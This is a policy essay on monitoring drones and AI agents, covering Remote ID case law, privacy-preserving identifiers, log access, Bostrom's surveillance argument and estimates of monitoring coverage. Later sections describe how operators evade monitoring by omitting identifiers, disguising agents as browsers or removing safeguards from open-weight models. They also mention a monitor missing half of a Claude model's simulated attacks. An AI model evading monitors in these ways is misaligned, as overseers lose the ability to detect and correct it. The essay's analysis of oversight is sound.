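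Drone records cover much less of a person's life, but they can still reveal who that person is. An FAA survey found that recreational pilots make about seven flights a month. If most of a pilot's flights start from the same back garden, anyone with a receiver and the public property records can probably identify the pilot without access to the FAA's register.

### *Brennan v. Dickson*

Tyler Brennan, a drone user and drone shop owner, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule as a warrantless search, but he lost. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something that people reasonably expect to keep private. Brennan challenged the whole rule before anyone had used it against him, so he had to show that it would be invalid in every circumstance.

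The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022) rests mainly on the fact that drones fly in public view. A pilot who flies a drone in shared airspace can't reasonably expect its location, or their own, to stay private during the flight. The FAA's Remote ID rule, which the case challenged, also exempts flights indoors or inside a netted enclosure.

That didn't settle the matter, because the Supreme Court had held that tracking someone in public can still be a search. Its earlier cases involved 28 days of a car's movements and 127 days of a phone's. The appeals judges gave three reasons why Remote ID was different:

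- The rule makes owners install a transmitter. It doesn't tell the police to monitor anyone, and a device that could track people isn't a search until somebody uses it that way.
- The information is brief and local. Recreational pilots fly for about 94 minutes a month, and a receiver has to be within about a mile. The rule also doesn't authorise anyone to store flights for later searches. The FAA had dropped a proposal for private companies to log them, and said it had no plans to log them itself.
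- The message contains a serial number and no name. Only the FAA could match the two, for reasons of airspace safety and security. Wider police access would first require a new privacy notice, with a chance for the public to comment.

The limits on storage and lookup thus mattered to the decision because they separated Remote ID from the tracking that the Supreme Court had condemned. The judges accepted that collecting drone data might one day violate a pilot's rights, and they left room for a later challenge by someone whom the government had tracked continuously or whose home it had exposed. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, a comment on the case, Vacek adds that they never decided how far the FAA's authority extends over the low airspace above private land.

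### What has changed since 2022

In June 2025, the White House ordered the FAA to give federal, state and local agencies automated, real-time access to the personal information behind Remote ID signals, as far as privacy law permits. DiSCVR, the FAA's lookup system, now returns an owner's name, phone number and address. According to Zoldi's *DiSCVR*, an officer can also draw a shape on a map to find the registered drones associated with that area. The Transportation Security Administration has made about 10,000 queries about registrations and last-known locations.

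Such lookups can spare innocent pilots trouble. Zoldi describes campus police who telephoned a drone's operator at home and confirmed that he had permission to map the area, without sending anyone out. But a search for a last-known location works only if somebody has stored it, and the judges in 2022 relied on there being no plan to store such data. The A50 researchers, working for the FAA, also stored a year of broadcasts. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, expect Remote ID data to go to cloud platforms or FAA databases.

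*Chatrie* also weakens the argument from brevity. The Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of a phone's location history is a search, and the average hobbyist flies for less than two hours a month. The argument from openness still holds, because a drone in flight is visible to everyone, while a phone goes indoors with its owner. A challenge to looking up one drone overhead would therefore probably still fail, but a challenge to searching months of stored control-station positions would have a better chance.

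### Does the reasoning reach an agent's logs?

It does apply to an agent identifier. When the dispatcher shows an airspace service the number D-12/7, it reveals about as much as a car's number plate does.

The instructions in a log are different because nobody can read them from the street, the operator may store them for months, and the text often identifies its writer even after someone removes the account name. *Chatrie* is a closer guide. The government argued that Google's users had given up their privacy by handing their data to a company, a principle from 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Supreme Court refused to apply that principle to people using their phones in ordinary ways. It also compared location history to emails, documents and calendars, which users regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. Instructions to an agent that runs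 someone's household seem similar to those personal records.

The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomes that comparison but concedes that it isn't binding law. The lawyer Fallon points to a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. An instruction typed to an agent resembles a search query at least as much as a calendar, so American courts could rule either way.

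The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so whether an AI company or an employer may read the logs it holds depends on contracts and data protection law. A firm's claim to read an instruction depends partly on its content. "Clear the backlog by six" is an ordinary work instruction, and the firm has a good claim to read it. "Help my father out of the bath" is private, even though the robot that receives it could injure him and so needs a log.

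### Hiding identities and positions

A drone could broadcast a new number on every flight, which only an authority could trace to its owner. The authority would hold a secret key *K* and produce each number with an encryption function *E*:

*temporary number = E(K, drone number, flight number)*

The authority can use *K* to reverse the calculation, while everyone else sees a number that looks random. Remote ID already allows temporary session numbers, and crewed aviation has a similar arrangement. *49 U.S.C. § 44114* requires the FAA to withhold a private aircraft's registration number from broad display if the owner asks, and owners can apply for a new electronic identifier, according to PolicyRisk.

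This makes some legitimate work harder. A resident who sees a drone over her house every evening can't show that it is always the same one, and a police officer with no connection to the authority can't look it up. AAAE, which represents airport executives, told the FAA that airports need aircraft owners' details for emergencies and to enforce noise rules, and asked for a secure database. *Ensuring Effective FAA Data Protections* (2026), from the business aviation group NBAA, reports that the first attempts to shield the register had unintended consequences.

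Temporary numbers also give less privacy than they seem to. If a drone flying at 15 metres per second changes its number between two broadcasts a second apart, the new number appears 15 metres from where the old one disappeared, so an observer can link the two. If all 200 drones leave from the same depot, anyone can tell whose they are.

Encrypting only the control station's position would protect pilots from angry strangers, and other aircraft don't need that position to avoid a collision. Police would still need to read it, but a key stored on phones at all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States would soon leak. Officers could instead send the encrypted position to a server that decrypts it and records the request, but this fails where there is no mobile signal.

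Blurring the position is simpler, but easy to get wrong. Suppose the transmitter adds a fresh random error, typically 500 metres in each direction, to every message. An observer who averages *n* messages reduces the error to

*500 / √n metres*

If the pilot's broadcast position has a new random error in each message, someone who averages five minutes of messages, sent once a second, can locate the pilot to within about 29 metres. Keeping the same error for a whole flight prevents this, but averaging a year of 84 flights from one garden would still locate the pilot to within about 55 metres. The error therefore has to stay the same for every flight from the same place. This makes the pilot harder for an officer to find, because a pilot who could be anywhere within 500 metres leaves about 0.8 square kilometres to search. The drone's position should stay exact, since nearby pilots rely on it.

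### Who may open the log

Logs can stay with the operator until an investigator has a legal order. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how many records a party sees and how much detail it gets (totals, records without names, or records with names). An independent adjudicator would approve access to records with names.

The operator may be the defendant, however, and have a reason to delete the log. The short values it sends to its insurer would reveal a deletion but couldn't restore the contents, so somebody else should hold an encrypted copy. Privacy protections can also keep records from investigators. Google moved location histories onto users' own phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*.

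An order could also open the log in stages. After a crash, it might release records of flights near the site, then the commands for one flight, and then the instructions that staff typed. The *Chatrie* warrant worked roughly like this, but the police and Google decided how to narrow the search. Justice Jackson thought that left them too much discretion without a judge's supervision, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Having a judge approve each stage would answer her objection but add hours or days.

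Another option is to let a program read everything and pass only its alarms to people. False alarms then reduce privacy as well as adding work. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million harmless actions a day, reviewers see about 10,000 records of harmless actions daily. A more careful second check might cut that to 100. Investigators could not search for patterns that the monitor wasn't programmed to find. Whoever controls the program could also quietly widen what counts as an alarm, unless outsiders can inspect its criteria.

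Short retention limits what a thief or a curious employee can find, but it also destroys evidence. Keeping all data for the same period is a poor compromise. The delivery firm could delete video of passers-by after three days unless an alarm or complaint concerned that flight. It could keep commands and telemetry for the three years in which a European victim may sue, with customers' addresses encrypted. If a bystander first complained on the fourth day, the video would be gone, but the telemetry could still prove where the drone had been.

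Recording who looks at the data takes an honest investigator almost no effort and helps guard against misuse. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which American police staff were fired, were suspended or resigned after misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up former partners or journalists. Somebody outside the agency should keep and check the access record. The agency should also eventually tell people that it looked them up, after a delay if they are under investigation.

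A workable scheme would give each party only what its task requires.

| Who asks | What they get | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with a phone | The drone's position and temporary number | Nothing |
| Officer at the scene | The operator's duty telephone number | A stated reason, which the system records |
| Accident investigator | Commands and telemetry for one flight | A written request that names the flight |
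| Detective | Staff instructions and unblurred video | A judge's order for each stage |
| Researcher | Totals by district, without names | Approval of the study |

The officer's row matters most for safety. An officer can call the person who can land a drone without reading anybody's instructions, so looking up that person can be fast while access to the log stays slow.

### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

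All these designs are based on the assumption that monitoring should go no further than a particular danger requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenged that assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck more than care. Nuclear weapons, for example, need materials that are hard to make. If some sand, metal and electricity had been enough, anyone with a grievance could have destroyed a city.

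He hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

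Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough. Suppose a million people could use the weapon and each had a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year. There would be 0.1 attempts a year on average, and the chance of at least one attempt within 50 years would be over 99%. If police stopped 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one got past them would be 39%. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to stop 99.8%.

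Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer looks at anything suspicious and can send help or police. He argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, that is a reason for far stronger policing and global governance, though other considerations may outweigh it. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system now. He acknowledges that building the capacity would be risky even if nobody meant to use it. To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and letting each see only what it needs.

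The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the main counterargument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). A worldwide totalitarian government that lasted for centuries would itself be a catastrophe, and better surveillance would make it harder to overthrow. The tags would let rulers find opponents before they could organise. Bostrom's safeguards help only while the independent parties stay independent, and a government that could watch those parties all the time would be well placed to end their independence.

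Errors would be a problem even under honest rulers. If the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people each day, officers would be looking at 80,000 innocent people daily. Everyone would live under surveillance from the first day, yet nobody can test whether a technology that would destroy civilisation is possible before someone invents it. Both points weaken the reply Bostrom could make, that this is a small sacrifice for preventing the end of civilisation.

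Bostrom's argument also applies only to weapons that almost anyone could make and that kill on an enormous scale, so it gives no reason to record everything a drone dispatcher's users type. It would apply to an AI agent that could run on a home computer and guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Even then, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders, which is far less intrusive than watching everyone. His case would be much harder to dismiss if no such checkpoint existed.

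### Power in a few hands

Monitoring AI agents can concentrate power even if nobody wears a tracking tag. A handful of companies rent out most of the world's computing power, and Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring these companies' users would amount to monitoring much of society. They also see a danger in letting websites and other services refuse agents that don't come from certified companies. Users might then have to accept a certified company even if it logs far too much or its agent works badly in their language.

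They propose several checks. Only high-risk services, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens, would require identifiers, and business uses would come before personal ones. Free, open-source identifier software and a non-profit issuer, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, would let people run their own agents without depending on a dominant company. Courts could count compliance in an operator's favour, so that services wouldn't have to turn away operators who don't comply. Companies would also disclose what data they collect and what governments request.

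Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards as a way to learn what works. Voluntary standards would suit an agent that books holidays, because a compulsory register would harm privacy more than it could improve safety. Arbel and colleagues' case for compulsory credentials is stronger for an agent that can injure strangers.

Governments concentrate power too. The Department of Homeland Security hosts DiSCVR, and under the AI Kill Switch Act its secretary could order an AI model shut down. One department could then look up who is flying a drone and shut down the model controlling it. Giving the two powers to different agencies would slow an abuse, but it would also slow an emergency response unless the agencies practised together.

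Cryptography can divide power within one system. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three can open a log and one alone reveals nothing. The operator, a court and an independent inspector could hold one each. If each had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be 2.8%. In an emergency, if each holder were unreachable one night in five, investigators would be unable to reach two of them about 10% of the time, compared with 20% if they depended on a single holder. Both figures assume that the holders are independent. If one minister could dismiss the inspector and also withdraw the operator's licence, that minister might in practice control two of the three shares.

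## How much monitoring can catch at scale

Splitting the key to a log among three holders is useful only if the agent has a log. Some dangerous agents will have no log, no identifier and no operator who responds. The public value of monitoring therefore depends on how many dangerous agents it reaches, and how often it does so in time.

### Five chances multiplied together

Because failures compound from one step of monitoring to the next, the chance of preventing a harm is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the authorities can identify half of all dangerous agents and observe 60% of those at the right moment. Their monitors recognise 90% of the dangers they observe, half of them in time, and 90% of attempts to stop the agent succeed:

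*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 12%*

About seven in eight harms would still happen, although no single step fails more than half the time. A perfect detector, which raises recognition from 0.9 to 1, would increase the share of harms prevented to only 13.5%. Raising identification from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to about 22%, and so would the same improvement in timing. A company that spends its whole budget on a better detector would therefore prevent fewer harms than one that makes either of these improvements.

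Some of these assumptions resemble measured figures. Half of US commercial drone registrations list Remote ID equipment, which matches the 0.5 assumed for identification, though nobody has checked how many of those drones transmit. The share is lower for software agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website can check. That is 23% of products, but the share of running agents may be different.

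The 0.9 for recognition is high for an agent that is actively attacking, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of the simulated attacks in its test of Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.5 for timing is plausible for drones, because 38% of the flights in ASSURE's data ended within five minutes. The figures for observation and successful stops are guesses. If identification is 23% and recognition is 50%, the total falls to about 3%.

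### Why the calculation fails when someone is hiding

Multiplying average chances works only if the steps fail independently. Someone who wants to avoid notice can lower several of the chances at once by leaving out identifiers, choosing equipment that doesn't report to anyone, and dividing the work among several services. Chan and colleagues point out that each part of an agent assembled this way may look too minor to justify monitoring.

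In the next example, careless operators run half of the dangerous agents and people avoiding notice run the other half. The averages are the same as before.

| Step | Careless operator | Operator avoiding notice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Observe it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Recognise the danger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do so in time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Stop the agent | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
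| **Harm prevented** | **42%** | **0.9%** | **21%** |

The overall figure is better than 12%, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the careless group. A government that quoted the 21% as its protection against attackers would overstate that protection by a factor of more than 20.

### Open-weight models

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it. Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, permanently removes the developer's power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

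The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. For hacking, which matters more to a water plant, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range.

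If a developer's monitoring is the main protection against a new ability, that protection may therefore last only three to seven months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They may have less warning in physical settings, because many harmful uses don't need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on long tasks, but that both can handle tasks that take less than eight hours. Sending a small drone a few text commands takes far less time than that.

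Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, however. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that a hosting company still handles the data when someone runs a model on a rented server. Monitoring becomes much harder when people use their own hardware, because the hosts are then small and scattered. Most people who use Ergo will have to rent computers, because its roughly 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 gigabytes even at four bits each, but much smaller models fit on a laptop.

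### Agents that don't declare themselves

Websites usually recognise an automated visitor by the name it sends with each request. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce this convention and that many visitors send false names. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in the index have traffic that looks like an ordinary browser's, and that 21 have no documented default for disclosing that they are AI.

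Websites are more likely to refuse agents that identify themselves. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 of the most popular websites with requests that differed only in the visitor's stated name. Among sites that would have served an ordinary browser, 21% refused requests naming ChatGPT's agent. Only 0.5% refused requests naming a different browser, Firefox. Most of the refusals did not appear in any published policy. An engineer whose purchasing agent keeps being refused can have it pose as a browser, which also removes it from any count of agents.

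Proof of identity changes that incentive. Chen and colleagues tested an AI company's own service, which sends requests from a published address, on pages that had been refused to their copy of it, which had no proof of identity. The service received 77% of them. If that held across all the sites, refusals would drop from 21% to about 5%. An airspace service or a laboratory supplier could likewise give verified agents faster access, which would give operators a reason to register.

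Companies also have undeclared agents on their own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a scan of nearly 10,000 developers' machines that found a server for connecting AI models to tools on 50.8% of them. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. A connection to a tool isn't necessarily an agent, and developers use AI more than most employees. But a developer at the water plant might install an agent on a laptop that can also connect to the pumps.

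### Home-built machines and foreign operators

A hobbyist can build a drone from general-purpose parts and free flight software. Such a drone has no manufacturer to install a transmitter, receive telemetry or send software updates. US law still requires most home-built drones to broadcast Remote ID, but the builder has to add the transmitter. There may be no register for home-built ground robots. Most people who build these machines are students, farmers or enthusiasts, so a ban on building them would mainly affect those groups.

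An operator abroad may be hard to stop even after being identified. Suppose the water plant traces dangerous commands to a company in another country. The plant can block the connection at once, but its government can't order the company to shut its agent down and has to ask the other government for help. A White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Some governments won't answer, and a few may be running such agents themselves.

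### Nobody knows how many agents there are

Coverage is the share of dangerous agents, or of their dangerous actions, that a monitoring system observes. Calculating it requires the total number of those agents or actions, and no sound count of either exists. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and mention a website that lists more than 600, but neither figure counts running copies, and one product may have millions. *How are AI agents used?* avoided the problem by counting tools. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, but only 35 disclosed how many people used their systems. About 43% of those systems had hundreds of users, while 26% had from tens of thousands to more than a million a day.

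*Detecting Shadow AI* also repeats a security vendor's claim that companies see roughly a third of the AI they use. This figure can't be used as an estimate of coverage without an explanation of how the vendor counted the AI that companies don't see.

Biologists have a method for estimating animals they can't count, and it would work here. Suppose a company's network records reveal 120 agents, a scan of its computers reveals 90, and 60 appear in both. The scan found half of the agents in the network records, so it probably found about half of all agents:

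*total ≈ 120 × 90 / 60 = 180*

The two searches found 150 different agents, so about 30 escaped both. The estimate is too low if an agent that escapes one search is also likely to escape the other, as a deliberately hidden agent would be.

A company can also test its coverage by planting harmless agents and counting how many its security team finds. Chen and colleagues checked their method in a similar way and recovered 97% of the differences they had planted in test websites. If a security team found 12 of 20 planted agents within a week, its coverage would be around 60%, though with so few tests the true figure could be between 36% and 81%. With the FAA's permission, a city could test its sensors by flying drones without transmitters past them.

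### Monitoring without the operator's help

An operator who cooperates with nobody still needs computing power, a machine and a target. Other people control many of these, and some of those people can intervene without knowing who the operator is.

| Who | What they can see | Burden on lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Who pays, how much computing they use, and where data goes | Identity checks, and a risk that the provider inspects private work |
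| Makers of machines and parts | Sales, and telemetry if the machine reports back | Delayed purchases, location tracking, and repairs that need the maker's approval |
| Owners of systems that agents enter | Every request to their own system | Refusals of honest agents, and extra proof of identity for people |
| Operators of sensors at protected sites | Anything that approaches, declared or not | Cameras on neighbours, and interruptions to legal flights |

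Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers look for large deployments, which use enough computing to stand out, and ask those customers to prove that their agents have identifiers and monitoring. This could reveal a swarm of thousands of agents but would miss a single agent steering one drone, because its server use would look like a small business's. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Such checks help investigators after an attack, but a customer with stolen documents may still pass them.

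Machine makers have the most influence where one company dominates the market, as DJI does with drones. Monitoring the sale of parts is less promising, because small motors and flight controllers go into toys, camera equipment and crop sprayers, and a seller would have little reason to suspect any particular buyer. The EU requires shops to report within 24 hours any suspicious purchases of certain chemicals used in explosives, but that rule is workable because few households need large amounts of them.

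The owner of a target system is usually in the best position to act, because it wants to protect itself, sees the agent's commands, and can refuse them whatever country they come from. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could get around an identifier requirement by using the ordinary website as a person would. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) offers a framework for recognising web agents from several layers of evidence. An industrial plant should be stricter than a shop about blocking visitors that look automated, because a shop could unfairly turn away people who use assistive software, whose activity can also look automated.

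Sensors around a site avoid the weakest step because they don't have to identify the drone first. Suppose radar spots 80% of hostile drones near an airport, and staff recognise 90% of those as dangerous. If they recognise 30% of the dangerous ones in time and stop half of those, that would prevent about 11% of the harm, compared with 0.9% for ordinary monitoring of people avoiding notice. Time is the main difficulty. If radar picks up a drone two kilometres away, flying towards the airport at 20 metres per second, staff have 100 seconds to confirm what it is, decide and act.

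Reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018 and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. Police never found an operator. Better sensors might have allowed the airport to reopen sooner by showing when the sky was clear of drones, even if they didn't help police find an operator.

### Incompatible logs and understaffed regulators

Outside observers see only fragments, which someone has to combine. The shared log format that Srikumar and Nguyen call for matters more as the number of companies grows. Twenty different formats would require translating between 190 pairs, while a common format would need only 20 translations, one for each company. The format would mostly help with accidents, since an attacker won't supply logs. It could still help investigators match a cloud company's records with those of the system the agent entered.

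Regulators also need people who can interpret the records. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The office offered senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000 and METR up to $340,000. The office also had no clear plan for getting the computing power to test models itself. National authorities share the work, and Germany has proposed 100 posts for its own authority.

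More staff wouldn't fill the gaps in the information regulators receive. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act relies mostly on reports that companies write before a product goes on sale, when nobody yet knows which tools customers will connect to it. The companies that make those tools largely fall outside the Act. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments collect data on actual use, such as how much each sector uses a model and which tools the model can reach. They warn that voluntary requests depend on goodwill, so the most careful companies may provide most of the data. Reporting should therefore be compulsory for agents that control machinery.

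### Accidents, deterrence or stronger targets?

The case for monitoring is strongest for accidents and careless operators, because these operators mostly don't hide and want to know about a fault before it injures somebody. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that monitoring saves lives only where someone can afford to act on the findings.

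Supporters of broader monitoring also expect it to deter attackers. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Suppose someone would gain $10,000 from an illegal flight and regards the punishment as equivalent to losing $200,000. If they only weighed gains against losses, they would give up the plan once the chance of getting caught passed 5%, so raising it from 1% to 2% would not deter them but raising it to 6% would. Tracing people after a flight raises that chance even when nobody could have stopped the flight. Monitoring might therefore discourage smugglers and reckless hobbyists, but it would probably do little to deter someone who is safe abroad or doesn't care about punishment.

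Others argue that the money should go into strengthening targets instead, because a limit built into a pump controller works against any agent. Suppose a country's water plants would otherwise suffer ten accidents and two attacks involving AI agents. At the table's rates for careless and hidden operators, about eight of the twelve would still happen with monitoring. With fixed limits that block 90% of both accidents and attacks, about one would. Adding monitoring to the limits would prevent less than half an incident more, so the plants should install the limits first.

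That argument applies to places with a controller, a fence or a locked door, but not to a street where a parcel drone could fall on people. The best protection there is to monitor the firms that fly drones overhead every day, most of which will cooperate, and to reserve radar and trained officers for airports, large events and the few other places where an attack would do the most damage.
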